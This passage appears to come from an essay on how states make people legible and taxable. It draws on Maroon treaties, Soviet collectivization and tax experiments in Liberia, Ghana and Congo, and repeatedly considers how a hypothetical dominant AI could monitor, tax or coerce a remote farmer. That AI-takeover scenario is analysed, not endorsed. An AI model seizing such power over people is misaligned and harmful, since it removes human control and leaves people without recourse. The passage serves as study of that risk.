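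The Wa, on the border between Burma and China, are a more recent example. *Mining, history, and the anti-state Wa* (2010) describes them as historically egalitarian and actively opposed to being ruled, though they traded widely. Today, according to PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, they have an army of 20,000 to 30,000 and a state that is independent in all but name, and they use mobile phones and Chinese currency. Steinmuller (2019) reports that plantations, mines and markets have replaced shifting cultivation there over about fifty years. The Wa now rely on guns, many of them Chinese, instead of on being hard to see. If one AI were dominant, there would be no neighbouring rival to supply those guns.

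### A treaty with escaped slaves

Maroons were people who had escaped from slavery in the Americas, and their descendants, living in their own communities. In Jamaica they held parts of the mountainous interior from 1655, when the English took the island from Spain. The colony fought a long war against them in the 1730s but couldn't win. Soldiers who marched into the Cockpit Country, a maze of steep limestone hills and sinkholes, walked into ambushes, and when they captured a settlement, the inhabitants had usually gone.

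On 1 March 1739 the colonial government signed a treaty with Cudjoe, the leader of the western Maroons. It recognised their freedom and granted them 1,500 acres. They could grow cash crops other than sugar, keep livestock, sell their produce under licence, and hunt anywhere at least three miles from a settlement. Cudjoe could punish crimes among his own people but could not impose the death penalty. The government signed a second treaty with the eastern Maroons later that year.

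In return, Cudjoe's people had to send back anyone who escaped from slavery in future, help the colony put down rebellions and repel invasions, keep roads open to their town, and let two white men live among them. The treaty named Cudjoe's successors and let the governor choose the leader after them. Recognition made the Maroons much easier for the colony to keep track of. Before 1739 the governor could only guess at the numbers and whereabouts of the bands he was fighting, but the treaty gave him a named leader, a bounded piece of land, a road to it and two residents who could write to him. It also gave the Maroons a reason to hunt future runaways for him.

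The arrangement didn't protect all of the Maroons. In 1795 war broke out again with the largest western settlement, Trelawny Town. When its people surrendered, the general who had fought them promised they would not have to leave the island. The governor said most of them had missed the deadline to surrender, and in 1796 he shipped more than 500 people to Nova Scotia. Accompong, a Maroon town that had stayed out of the fighting, kept its land and still exists.

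The government made peace in 1739 because conquest was costing it more than it could gain. An AI with cheap, expendable machines might never reach that point. If it did sign a treaty with the farmer's district, nobody could hold it to the terms.

### Ruling through people who knew the village

Most premodern empires sold the job of dealing with their subjects, or gave it to people who already knew them, rather than trying to keep track of everyone themselves.

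Under tax farming, a ruler auctions the right to collect a district's taxes. The winner owes the treasury a fixed sum and keeps whatever he collects above it. Each bidder estimates what the district can yield, and competition should push the bids towards those estimates, so the ruler gets a rough valuation of villages that none of his officials has visited. The valuation is unreliable if the bidders collude or misjudge the yield. In 61 BCE the company that had bought the taxes of Rome's province of Asia told the Senate that it had bid far too much, and two years later Julius Caesar cancelled a third of what it owed.

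A tax collector with a one-year contract will take the seed corn if he can, because next year's harvest belongs to somebody else. One who holds the contract for decades has a reason to leave the village able to farm, but he also has time to build up power of his own. The Ottoman treasury, short of cash, began to sell tax farms for life in 1695, and some of the provincial families who gained control of them became very hard to remove.

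In the hills of southwest China, Ming and Qing emperors ruled through hereditary chiefs, which was cheaper than governing directly. The emperors gave the chiefs titles and seals, and the chiefs owed tribute and soldiers in return. The emperor didn't have to know who lived in the villages. In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor wanted more control and replaced many chiefs with appointed magistrates. A large revolt followed in Guizhou in 1735.

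Landlords could do the same job, and the estates of the Apion family in Byzantine Egypt show how this could affect tenants. In a letter that DeLong quotes in Cato Unbound, the indebted tenant Anoup begs his landlord, Flavius Apion, for relief that the landlord's own men had already refused him. Even Apion, it seems, ruled his tenants through agents he might not fully control. Anoup's only leverage was that he couldn't stay on the land without help.

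Emperor Justinian tried to intervene in 542, ordering that anyone who kept soldiers for private business for more than thirty days would lose property and that the soldiers could face death. But enforcing the order depended on a bureaucracy that Flavius Apion had headed.

DeLong follows the historian Peter Sarris, who sees landlords like the Apions as taking over powers that belonged to the state. Others, notably Jean Gascou, think the great estates carried out public duties with the government's approval, which would make their armed men look less like usurpers. On either reading, Anoup took his plea to the estate rather than to the emperor. Being hidden from the capital had left him in the power of local people who could observe him closely.

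The farmer could be in a similar position. If a dominant AI decided that her valley wasn't worth the trouble, the strongest family there might have nobody to fear. If the AI ruled through that family instead, it would be backing her landlord with its power, and it might never learn how he used it.

### Making people legible by force

Twentieth-century governments could deal with the countryside more directly. Two of them, the Soviet Union and Tanzania, moved tens of millions of people into units that officials could count.

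In 1928 Soviet agriculture consisted of about 25 million household farms. Officials couldn't tell how much grain each had, and peasants held it back when the state's price was low. From late 1929 the government forced them into collective farms. Brigades from the towns took animals and tools, and in 1930 and 1931 the police deported about 1.8 million people whom officials labelled kulaks, or rich peasants. More than half of all households had joined by March 1930. Then Stalin briefly eased the pressure, and so many left that the share fell below a quarter by the autumn. The government resumed the campaign, and by 1937 it had 93 percent of households in roughly 240,000 collective farms, about one for every hundred farms that officials had needed to watch in 1928.

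Soviet collectivization raised the state's grain collection from about 11 million tonnes in 1928 to about 23 million in 1931, though the harvest was no larger. But it was a catastrophe for food production. Many peasants killed their animals instead of handing them over, and the numbers of cattle and horses roughly halved in five years. Between five and eight million people died in the famine of 1931 to 1933. The government kept taking grain during the famine, and in early 1933 it stopped peasants from leaving the worst-hit regions of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food. Historians still disagree about how far Stalin meant to starve Ukrainians in particular.

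The Kazakhs, many of whom were nomadic herders, suffered most in proportion to their numbers. Officials took their animals and forced them to settle, often in places without the food or water to support them. About 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, including more than a third of all Kazakhs. Hundreds of thousands of others fled, some into China. The herders' way of life had made them exceptionally difficult to tax, and it depended on moving.

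Tanzania's campaign was far less deadly. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farmers to live in villages, where the government could give them schools, clinics and clean water. Few moved voluntarily, so in November 1973 he announced that everyone must live in a village by the end of 1976. Soldiers and militiamen loaded families onto lorries and sometimes burned their houses so they couldn't go back. At least five million people moved, and the government soon reported that about 13 million were living in registered villages.

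Officials liked to line the new houses up along a road, where they could easily inspect them. This put many farmers on soil they didn't know, or too many miles from their fields to guard the crop against birds and pigs. Food production fell, and in 1974 and 1975 the country spent much of its foreign currency on imported grain. Drought and the jump in oil prices were partly to blame, so it's hard to say how much of the shortage the moves caused. The villages made it easier to provide schools and clinics. But the modern, productive farming that Nyerere hoped for didn't appear, and over the following years some families gradually moved back towards their old land.

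### Controlling people and getting results from them

In both countries the government got people to live where it wanted them, and in the Soviet Union it also got the grain. Neither government got the productive farms it said it wanted. Force works best on things an outsider can check, such as a sack of grain or an occupied house. People working under threat have little reason to weed carefully or to notice that a cow is ill.

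Soviet collective farmers often worked with much more care for themselves than in the collective's fields. The government allowed each household a small plot and a few animals, and by the late 1930s these supplied most of the milk and meat that came from collective farms.

This kind of resistance doesn't require a leader. Scott's *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the study of a Malaysian rice village discussed earlier, describes how farmers evaded the Islamic tithe. They owed part of their harvest to the provincial religious authorities and thought that little of it came back to the village's poor. Rather than protest, they declared less land than they farmed, handed over less rice than they had declared, and wetted the rice or mixed in straw and stones to make up the weight. Scott estimated that the authorities received about 15 percent of what the villagers legally owed. The collector lived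 among the villagers and had little wish to denounce them.

Fear can make false reporting worse, because it affects the officials too. The Soviet census of January 1937 counted 162 million people, several million fewer than Stalin had led everyone to expect, largely because of the famine. The government suppressed the results, arrested the statisticians who had produced them, and shot some of them. The next census, in 1939, reported a figure closer to what Stalin wanted. A ruler who punishes statisticians for unwelcome results may control them completely and still be unable to learn from them how many subjects he has.

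How far these limits would bind a dominant AI depends largely on what it wanted. Cheap sensors could expose wet rice and undeclared fields, and an AI could weigh the sacks itself instead of trusting a collector. If it had no use for the farmer's work, her carelessness wouldn't matter to it. But if it wanted her to keep farming, and to do it well, it would need her to tell it that the bottom field floods every third year, and to act on this when nobody was checking. It could threaten her for staying silent only if it already knew she had something to tell.

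### What chosen cases can show

Historians and social scientists had reasons for choosing all these cases, but one case is still enough to refute a general claim. The Ifugao and Cudjoe's Maroons show that an empire with far greater resources than a small community could fail for decades to conquer it. A case can also show how something happened. The Soviet figures show that grain deliveries can double while farming collapses, which isn't obvious in advance.

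We can't use these cases to estimate how often escape succeeded, because the groups that lasted left better records. Fugitives who won a treaty left a document with dates and acreages, while a dozen people whose camp lasted three weeks before a patrol found it may have left a line in a planter's account book, or nothing. For the same reason, nobody can say what share of the lowland peasants who ran for the hills got there. People who write about resistance give even less attention to the many villages that simply paid their taxes.

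Scott's book has this problem on a large scale, because Scott picks groups from around the world that resemble his hill peoples. In a review quoted in a reader's comment on the Understanding Society post, the anthropologist Fredrik Barth complained of "brief comparisons and one-liners" and asked for features that could be systematically compared. Pepinsky knew of no direct answer to the question of when states form in highlands. To answer it, someone would have to list highland areas, whether or not they had kings, and then see what the ones with kings had in common.

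The past cases also have a limitation that choosing different ones could not fix. Every ruler in these cases needed human soldiers, and almost every one wanted something from the people he was pursuing. The Jamaican government gave up when the war became too expensive, but no record can show what it would have done if the war had cost almost nothing.

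## Statistical studies of crops, minerals, distance and rule

Economists and political scientists have compared hundreds of societies, villages or countries, including uneventful ones, to avoid relying on hand-picked cases. But places under tight government control also tend to be richer, flatter and better schooled, and any of these differences might explain the control. The stronger studies therefore look for an accident, such as a jump in the price of a metal, that changed how easily rulers could see or reach people but little else.

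### Grain and hierarchy

Scott's hill farmers protected themselves with crops that soldiers had to dig up one by one. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) builds a similar idea into a theory of where states come from. Cereals ripen at a predictable time and families have to store enough to last the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry away food that keeps. Farmers can harvest cassava all year round, but it rots soon afterwards. Roots and tubers are also about 70 percent water, which makes them heavy to transport.

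Mayshar and colleagues argue that taking grain from farmers can create a surplus, whereas an older theory, going back to Adam Smith, holds that farming produced a surplus that then paid for rulers. In their account, a collector can take stored grain even from farmers who have none to spare. The population then shrinks, the remaining farmers have more land each and grow more than they eat, and the elite takes the difference.

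Their first test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a 1967 database of more than 1,200 societies as they were before industrialisation. It ranks each society's political organisation from 1 (no authority above the local community) to 5 (a large state). Among the 952 societies they compare, those that lived mainly on cereals ranked about 0.7 levels higher than the others.

That gap might exist because kings ordered their subjects to plant grain. To rule this out, Mayshar and colleagues use an instrument, something that affects the choice of crop but that no king could have influenced. Theirs is the number of calories a hectare could yield from the best cereal minus the number it could yield from the best root or tuber. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates these yields for a given climate, without irrigation. Where this cereal advantage is one standard deviation larger (a typical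 difference between places), a society is about 20 percentage points more likely to live mainly on cereals.

They estimate that growing cereals raises a society by about 1.2 levels of hierarchy, or 0.9 when they compare societies on the same continent. One level is the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Land productivity made no detectable difference once they allowed for crop type. The estimates use only the part of crop choice that the instrument predicts, and this reasoning fails if climate affects hierarchy other than through crop choice, for instance through tropical disease.

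Mayshar and colleagues also look at where ancient cities stood. They divide the map into squares one degree across and check which wild relatives of modern crops could grow in each. Of the squares with wild relatives of cereals but none of roots or tubers, 21 percent had a city by AD 400, compared with 1.3 percent of the other squares.

Their best evidence on causation comes from the exchange of crops that followed Columbus's voyages. Before 1500 the Americas had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes, but maize was their only major cereal. The Old World had the other main cereals, and yams were its only major tuber. Once crops had crossed in both directions, the advantage of cereals over tubers changed almost everywhere, by amounts that depended on the local climate. Across 151 present-day countries between 1000 and 1950, a one-standard-deviation increase in that advantage raised a 0-to-1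 index of hierarchy by 0.19. Before 1500, the index had not followed a different path in the countries where the advantage would later grow most.

The timing doesn't fit the crop explanation well, though. Most of the rise in hierarchy came in the sixteenth century, but Mayshar and colleagues note that farmers in Europe and Africa took up American crops only in the seventeenth. Europeans also conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century. Excluding the years when countries were colonies or protectorates cuts the estimate by about a third, so conquest probably explains some but not all of the pattern.

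Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication that is also called *The Origin of the State*, reran the test on the *Ethnographic Atlas*. With the original data and code they got almost exactly the same numbers. They then tried other choices that seemed equally reasonable, and the result often weakened:

- When they capped the most extreme 3 percent of values of the instrument, the main estimate fell by half. Chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero about one time in five.
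- When they dropped societies with no recorded main crop, hierarchy rose with dependence on farming, whether people grew cereals or tubers.
- When they allowed for broad climate zones, the effect of cereals became statistically insignificant in several versions, and in one of them land productivity mattered instead.

It's hard to tell whether the cereal advantage or general land quality is responsible, partly because land with a large cereal advantage is usually good land in general. The correlation between the two measures is nearly 0.8. Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the ancient cities or the exchange of crops.

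Later work gives the theory some support. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated the order in which their customs appeared. Grain growing most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause of them. They warn that their model's assumptions limit what can be concluded about causes. In particular, a family tree of languages is a poor guide if farmers learned to grow grain from neighbours who spoke an unrelated language.

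Taxable grain may also have been necessary for early governments without being the reason they formed. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, study places in southern Iraq where a river shifted away. Families could no longer irrigate privately and needed shared canals. States, canals and tribute followed, which suggests people accepted a government because they needed someone to coordinate the work. The blog post *The Origins of States* summarises research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who think the type of crop matters less than whether people lived on rich land they couldn't easily leave.

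Thieves may leave a crop alone even when they can see it, because they don't think it is worth stealing. An earlier draft by Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2019) mentions women in Malawi who grow bitter, toxic cassava because thieves prefer the sweet kind, even though the bitter kind takes much more work to prepare. Satellite images wouldn't make the bitter cassava more attractive to steal, but a machine that could dig, process and carry the roots cheaply might. An AI doesn't eat, so it would have reason to take a farmer's maize only if it wanted food for someone else.

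### Coltan, gold and silver

Crops change over centuries, but armed groups in eastern Congo have moved in and begun taxing people within months. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) studies 239 villages and the 411 mining sites attached to them. Ten surveyors spent a week in each village, working with local elders and randomly chosen households to reconstruct from their memories what had happened there each year since 1995.

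The sites mainly produced coltan, an ore used in electronics, or gold. Coltan is bulky, and porters carried it from the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner produced between 0.1 and 10 grams a day, which he could hide in his clothes or swallow.

In 2000 Sony announced a new games console, and speculation drove the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. Armed groups fought for the mines. The share of coltan districts that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points that year, compared with about 25 points in gold districts. The winners often became what the economist Mancur Olson called stationary bandits, who hold a territory and tax it regularly instead of robbing it once. They taxed the coltan as it left and protected the people who dug it.

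The price of gold rose later, mostly after 2006, and by 2012 it had reached up to six times its earlier level. This time the armed groups couldn't see the gold, so they taxed the miners and the market. They settled in villages that were on average ten hours' walk from the mine, where the miners' families lived and spent the money. There they sold permits to work in the mines, taxed each adult and food sales at the market, and set up offices and courts to support the collection.

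To show that the prices caused these changes, Sánchez de la Sierra compares each district with itself over time and uses American prices, which Congolese gunmen couldn't control. Congo produced less than 0.1 percent of the world's gold. It produced perhaps up to 20 percent of the world's coltan, but the price spike came from demand for the console, and the coltan results hold when he uses only the years 1999 to 2001.

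The two booms may also have differed because different groups were in charge. Independent militias led the move into the coltan mines, while members of the Congolese army, which had absorbed many former rebels after a 2003 peace agreement, did most of the taxing during the gold boom. The soldiers might have preferred villages for reasons unrelated to how easily a miner can hide gold. Coltan also left by plane, and the effect came mainly from mines near airports, so control of a transport route may have mattered as much as the bulk of the ore.

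If the explanation is right, the farmer gains little by hiding one activity while others stay visible. An AI that couldn't tell how many beans she had harvested could charge her a toll at the bridge on the way to market, or tax the salt and cloth she brings home. To avoid these charges she would have to stop trading, and she would lose more than she would have paid.

Taxing a village doesn't take much technology either. One group that Sánchez de la Sierra describes had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017. It controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults, using a census of each village and help from the chiefs. One member for every sixteen taxpayers would be a heavy burden for a government with millions of subjects, but machines could take over much of the work.

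Spain's kings had a similar difficulty with Mexican silver until the patio process, introduced in the 1550s, made it easier to track. The process used mercury to separate silver from its ore, and the Crown controlled the sale of mercury, so officials could estimate a mine's output from how much mercury it bought. Francisco Garfias and Emily Sellars argue in *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) that this kind of information makes powerful local intermediaries less useful to a ruler. He can monitor his own officials, and he has a reason to pay for censuses and tax offices that would have brought him little under indirect rule.

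*Fiscal Legibility and State Development* reports that royal officials replaced intermediaries more often in mining districts after the change, and the Crown later invested more in gathering information there. But the process also made poorer ores worth refining, so the king may have sent his own officials both because mining districts had become more valuable and because he could observe them better.

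### Ages ending in 0 and 5

Studies of grain and silver cover one activity at a time. The clustering of census ages on 0 and 5 is a broader measure of legibility, and the usual way to summarise it is the Myers index. Let *s*<sub>*d*</sub> be the percentage of people whose reported age ends in the digit *d*, after an adjustment for the fact that populations usually contain more younger people than older ones. If everyone knew their age, each digit would have about 10 percent, so the index adds up the gaps and halves the total:

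*M* = ½ × Σ |*s*<sub>*d*</sub> − 10|.

Suppose 28 percent of people give an age ending in 0, 20 percent give one ending in 5, and each of the other eight digits gets 6.5 percent. The gaps from an even 10 percent share are 18, 10 and eight times 3.5, which add up to 56. The index is half of that, 28. At least 28 percent of the people would have to change their last digit to spread the ages evenly across the ten digits.

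The political scientists Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, treat accurate ages in a census as a sign of the state's presence. People learn their exact ages partly because officials keep asking for them, for example when enrolling a child in school or issuing an identity card. In a 2017 article, Lee and Zhang applied this measure to 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012 and found that countries with more accurate ages tended to collect more tax and provide better public services. Their explanation is that a government that knows its people can check who is contributing and who is breaking the rules.

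They have no equivalent of the games console, so their case rests on comparing countries and adjusting for other differences. Causation could therefore run the other way, since a government with plenty of tax revenue can build schools, where children learn their ages. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari examine the Italian census of 1871 and ask whether clustered ages reflect poor arithmetic, local culture or a weak state. They conclude that accurate ages are best read as a sign of cultural and institutional modernisation in general. Vom Hau and colleagues add detailed histories of Argentina and Chile to their own cross-country statistics. The histories help establish the order of events, and vom Hau and colleagues also conclude that better information helped governments raise revenue. But the histories cover only two countries, and a government determined to raise more tax might have improved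 its statistics for that reason.

The link between knowing people's ages and being able to tax or help them might not hold for an AI. The farmer's guess that she is forty, when she is forty-three, matters because it shows that she has had few dealings with clinics, schools and registry offices, through which a government also taxes and helps people. Learning her exact age would not by itself raise more tax. An AI could estimate her age from a photograph without building any of these places, but it would then have a record of her and no office in the valley to act on it.

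### Distance from the capital

Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou (2014), in *National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa*, use the borders that European powers drew across Africa, which split the homelands of more than 200 ethnic groups. People on either side of such a border share a language and much of their history and farm similar land, but live under different governments. If national institutions matter, the side with less corruption and more reliable courts should be better off.

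Michalopoulos and Papaioannou measure prosperity by the light satellites record at night. On average, the better-governed side of a border was no brighter than the other. Near the capitals, the side with better institutions was brighter, but the difference faded with distance. In remote border areas, it seems to have mattered little which government was formally in charge.

Comparing members of the same group removes many rival explanations, but not all. Night lights are a crude measure for places without electricity, because two unlit valleys look the same from space even if the families in one eat much better. People also trade and marry across these borders, which may spread one country's advantages to the other side. Borders close to a capital are also unusual. Kinshasa and Brazzaville, for example, face each other across the Congo River.

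The study also can't show why influence fades. Officials might find the journey too slow and expensive, or the government might see little to gain from a poor district with few voters.

For a dominant AI, distance might be better measured from the nearest machine that could carry out its commands, and from the fuel and spare parts that machine needed, than from the capital. The commands themselves would reach a remote district as quickly as a nearby one, provided there was a working link.

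### Lower costs and different motives

Suppose a ruler gains *V* from governing a district, and it costs him *S* to find out what is going on there and *M* to move people, goods and weapons in and out. He governs it if

*V* ≥ *S* + *M*.

With *V* = 50, *S* = 40 and *M* = 30, the ruler stays away because the total cost is 70. If sensors reduce *S* to 5, the total cost falls to 35 and he moves in. But if he has no use for the district's taxes and *V* is only 10, he stays away even with the sensors. Researchers usually observe only whether the ruler came, and the accidents they rely on often change more than one term. The patio process lowered *S* and probably raised *V*. Distance raises *M* but may also lower *V*.

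Hidden gold and unreported harvests are mostly problems of detection, which machines could reduce a great deal. Scanners that detect gold on a miner already existed during the Congolese boom, but they were too expensive to use there. Better detection wouldn't solve transport problems such as the ten-hour walk to the mine and the weight of cassava. For those, an AI would need vehicles that can cope with mud and steep paths, and some way of repairing them when they break down.

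Some gaps in rule come from a shortage of staff. When coltan became valuable, armed groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in nearby villages, apparently because they could earn more by using their limited resources at the mines. An AI with plenty of machines wouldn't have to choose between the mines and the villages.

The need for revenue is harder to set aside, because it is present in all this evidence. Armed groups came to the mines when there was something to tax, and the grain theory assumes an elite that wanted food. Wanting revenue also gave rulers a reason to protect people, which an AI that needed no taxes would lack. Sánchez de la Sierra found that households were better off under a stationary bandit from a local militia or the Congolese army than without one, although bandits from outside groups brought no such benefit.

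A dominant AI might also value places differently. A tax collector has little interest in a poor valley ten hours from the nearest road, but an AI looking for people who might be secretly building weapons could find that valley more interesting than a market town because it knew so little about the valley.

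## Experiments in making people identifiable to government

The patio process made Mexican silver easier to track and also made more of it worth mining. Those two effects can't be separated in hindsight, but an experiment can isolate the effect of identification. Since about 2010, economists have worked with tax offices and welfare departments in several poor countries to decide by lottery which people or places would get a new form of identification first. Because the selection doesn't depend on wealth or honesty, if those chosen first later pay or receive different amounts from the rest, the identification is the most likely reason.

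Most of these experiments concern property tax. An owner can't move or hide a house, so if officials fail to collect the tax, they probably don't know whose house it is, can't find it again, or can't make the owner pay.

### Notices with a name and a photograph

In Monrovia, Liberia's capital, only about 5 percent of taxable properties were on the tax register when Okunogbe began working with the Liberia Revenue Authority. In 2014 contractors went door to door in one part of the city, recording owners' names and photographing their buildings. They skipped hotels, banks and other valuable properties because the authority didn't want to experiment on its best prospects. Ebola then halted the fieldwork, and the tax notices didn't go out until March 2017.

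A lottery assigned each of 464 property owners one of four notices. The first was a generic letter to "Dear Property Owners" explaining how to pay. The second added the owner's name and a photograph of the property, the third instead added the legal penalties for not paying, and the fourth included all of these. The rise in payment mentioned earlier, from 2 percent to over 8 percent, is the difference between the generic letter and the full notice in the 2025 version of Okunogbe's study.

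Neither the personal details nor the penalties had a detectable effect alone, but the groups were small, so either may have had some effect. Okunogbe's 2023 figures rule out a gain of more than about 5 percentage points from the name and photograph, but not a gain of 4 points, which would have nearly tripled payment. The full notice clearly outperformed each partial one. Owners who received it were still more likely to pay in the fourth year, and the extra tax covered the project's cost within a year.

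The authority rarely imposed the heavier penalties. It needed a court ruling to close or seize a building, so its officials usually did no more than send letters, visit, and post a notice on the property for 72 hours. Owners were therefore responding to what they thought might happen. A second experiment tested this on people who had paid the tax at least once and then stopped.

The owners were hard to find even though they were on the register, because their addresses were entries such as "18th Street" or "Catholic Hospital community". A team that asked around for 1,382 properties located only 728, and the final sample was 529 owners. Every notice had the name, the photograph and the penalties, but some, chosen by lottery, had an extra sentence warning that the property was in the current batch for intensive follow-up. About 28 percent of owners who got the warning paid, compared with about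 21 percent of those who did not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 7 times in 100, so the evidence is weaker than in the first experiment.

The warning had no effect after the first year. Okunogbe found little sign that the authority had acted on it, and the owners who responded tended to live in areas where officials had collected more arrears before. A bluff seems to work briefly, and better where people have seen officials carry out threats. In terms of the compliance condition, the letter raised owners' estimate of *q*, the chance of punishment, but hardly changed *q* itself. A dominant AI could send machines to carry out the threat, and the effect might then last, though nobody has tested that.

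Monrovia's trouble with enforcement is not unusual. Okunogbe cites research on tax audits in Pakistan, where the government initially recovered less than 2 percent of the money its auditors detected. The rest went into a long appeals process.

### What collectors did with the time they saved

Tax officials in Ghana often can't deliver a tax bill, so they never get as far as enforcing it. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, surveyed all 216 of the country's local governments. In the average district, 27 percent of properties had a number on a named street, and collectors delivered 43 percent of the bills. One bill gave the location as "Opposite Presec School".

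In 2021 researchers ran an experiment in Madina, a fairly prosperous urban municipality. Each of its 56 tax collectors had about 145 bills and six weeks to work through them, and earned an 8 percent commission on what they brought in. Half of the collectors, chosen by lottery, also got a tablet with a map that showed their own location and that of the property on the bill.

The collectors with tablets delivered 27 percent more bills (about 102 each instead of 81) and collected 103 percent more tax (about 1,685 cedis each instead of 829). Each bill they delivered therefore brought in roughly 60 percent more money (2.03 ÷ 1.27 = 1.60), which suggests that the tablets did more than help them find more houses.

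Dzansi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the collectors spent their time. Without a tablet, a collector would have needed about nine weeks just to deliver all his bills. The tablet cut the time per delivered bill by 63 percent. Both groups worked the same number of hours, but collectors with tablets spent about two and a half times as long on tasks other than delivery. They went back to owners more often, stayed longer, and learned who had a good income, who had cash on hand and who understood the tax. The tablet held none of this information. The collectors then concentrated on the households most likely to pay.

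The tablet didn't seem to raise payments by impressing or frightening owners, since households in both groups held similar views of the government and its ability to enforce the tax. To see how much the use of time mattered, Dzansi and colleagues modeled how a collector divides his working day. The model predicts that a tablet raises revenue by 77 percent if he can rearrange his day after getting it, but by only 46 percent if he can't. Rearranging the day explains a good part of the revenue gap, though the model still falls short of the 103 percent increase they observed.

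The tablets also seem to have increased bribery. Because few people will admit to paying a bribe, interviewers asked 4,334 households whether collectors in their area were likely to ask for unofficial payments or pocket the tax. About 14 percent thought so where collectors had no tablet, compared with about 25 percent where they had one. *The promise and pitfall of technology*, an earlier summary of the results from the International Growth Centre, reports suggestive evidence that the extra bribes fell mainly on the poorest quarter of households, while the increase in official payments came from richer ones. The question measures suspicion as much as bribery, and people might suspect a collector more simply because he visits more often. Still, there is no sign that the extra tax was money the collectors had previously kept.

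The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment covered 56 collectors in one town during a pandemic. But a smaller pilot in 2019 gave similar results, with 32 percent more bills and 79 percent more tax.

For a dominant AI, the experiment suggests that a map is worth more when someone uses the saved hours to talk to people.

### What a chief's knowledge is worth

The tax collectors in Madina had to learn about households from scratch. In Kananga, a Congolese city of more than a million people, the provincial government could turn to city chiefs who already knew the households. These chiefs are long-standing residents, nominated by neighbourhood elders, who settle disputes and organise road and bridge repairs. Earlier rulers also relied on people like them, but did not test the approach in a controlled comparison.

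*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2021) studied the government's 2018 property tax campaign, which covered 356 neighbourhoods and about 45,000 properties. A lottery assigned tax collection to agents of the tax ministry in some neighbourhoods and to local chiefs in others. The tax was the same everywhere, about $2 a year for a mudbrick house and $9 for a cement one, and chiefs and agents had the same training and pay. In the chiefs' neighbourhoods 9.5 percent of owners paid, compared with 6.3 percent in the agents' neighbourhoods, and revenue was 44 percent higher.

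The chiefs may have done better because they knew who could pay, because people respected or feared them, or because they lived nearby and could visit more often. Another group of neighbourhoods helps to separate these explanations. There, a ministry agent first spent half a day with the chief, who went through the register line by line and rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. The agents then collected the tax without the chief, so they had his information but not his authority or the advantage of living nearby.

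These agents got 2.2 percentage points more owners to pay than agents who hadn't consulted a chief. The chiefs' own advantage was 3.2 points, so about two-thirds of it seems to have come from knowledge that a chief could pass on in half a day. Two other results support this reading:

- When all collectors had to visit every house in order to register it, chiefs collected no more than agents, so they don't seem to have been more persuasive at the door.
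- Agents gained more from consulting chiefs who had done well on a quiz about randomly chosen households in their neighbourhood.

Much of the local knowledge that mattered here fitted on a three-point scale, though Scott describes such knowledge as hard to write down. It fitted because the tax ministry wanted to know only one thing about each household. Perhaps some of the missing third was the kind of thing a chief might know, such as that a widow gets money from her son at the end of the month. The farmer's elder could probably tell an AI in an afternoon who in the village has money, but would need longer to explain why she left a strip of land unploughed and what would happen if someone else planted it.

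The chiefs in Kananga seem to have answered honestly, since the owners they recommended were also the kind who paid when chiefs collected the tax. But the tax was $2 for most households, and an elder might be less willing to help an AI that demanded much more, such as half the harvest.

Chiefs were also about 2 percentage points more likely than agents to take bribes, but they assessed properties more accurately and were more likely to exempt elderly and disabled owners, as the law required. Balán and colleagues calculate that the government should prefer its own agents only if it thinks a dollar of bribes does at least 15 times as much harm as a dollar of net revenue does good. Their calculation covers only one campaign, and chiefs who collect taxes for many years might become harder to control.

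### How weak enforcement limits the tax rate

More than nine in ten owners in Kananga paid nothing, whoever came to collect. One might expect the government to make up for this by charging the others more. Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2024), in *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, show why that would have failed. In the same campaign, the government used a lottery to charge 38,028 owners either the usual tax or a reduced one. Their results, with revenue worked out from them, were:

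| Tax charged, as a share of the usual amount | Owners who paid | Revenue per 100 owners (1 = one payment at the usual amount) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6% | 5.6 |
| 83% | 6.7% | 5.6 |
| 67% | 10% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 13% | 6.5 |

Suppose *t* is the tax as a fraction of the usual amount. A straight line fitted to the four results puts the percentage of owners who pay at about 20.3 − 15.3*t*. Revenue per 100 owners is then

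*t* × (20.3 − 15.3*t*),

which is highest at *t* = 20.3 / (2 × 15.3), or about 0.66. Bergeron and colleagues likewise estimate that the government would have raised the most money by cutting the tax by about a third. Owners weren't responding to a bargain, because fewer than 3 percent knew that they had received a discount.

The tax rate that raises the most revenue depends on enforcement. Some owners' tax letters mentioned the consequences of not paying, while others only said that paying was important. Among owners whose letters mentioned the consequences, this rate was 41 percent higher. Bergeron and colleagues also estimate that replacing the weakest quarter of collectors with average ones would raise the rate by 42 percent.

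Weak enforcement therefore protects people in two ways, because many of them don't pay and the government does best to ask everybody for less. An AI with a machine for every village would have reason to raise the farmer's tax as well as collect it. But enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the government in Kananga didn't accept part payments, so an owner with half the money counted as paying nothing.

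### Moving to what the authority can't see

Even people who respond to a demand may not pay much more. In Ecuador, the tax authority used reports from firms' customers and credit card, customs and bank records to estimate the firms' actual sales. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to firms whose tax returns showed less, asking them to correct the returns within ten working days. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, treat this as a natural experiment, meaning that officials rather than researchers introduced the change. The authority chose which firms to notify partly by the size of the discrepancy, so these firms were not typical.

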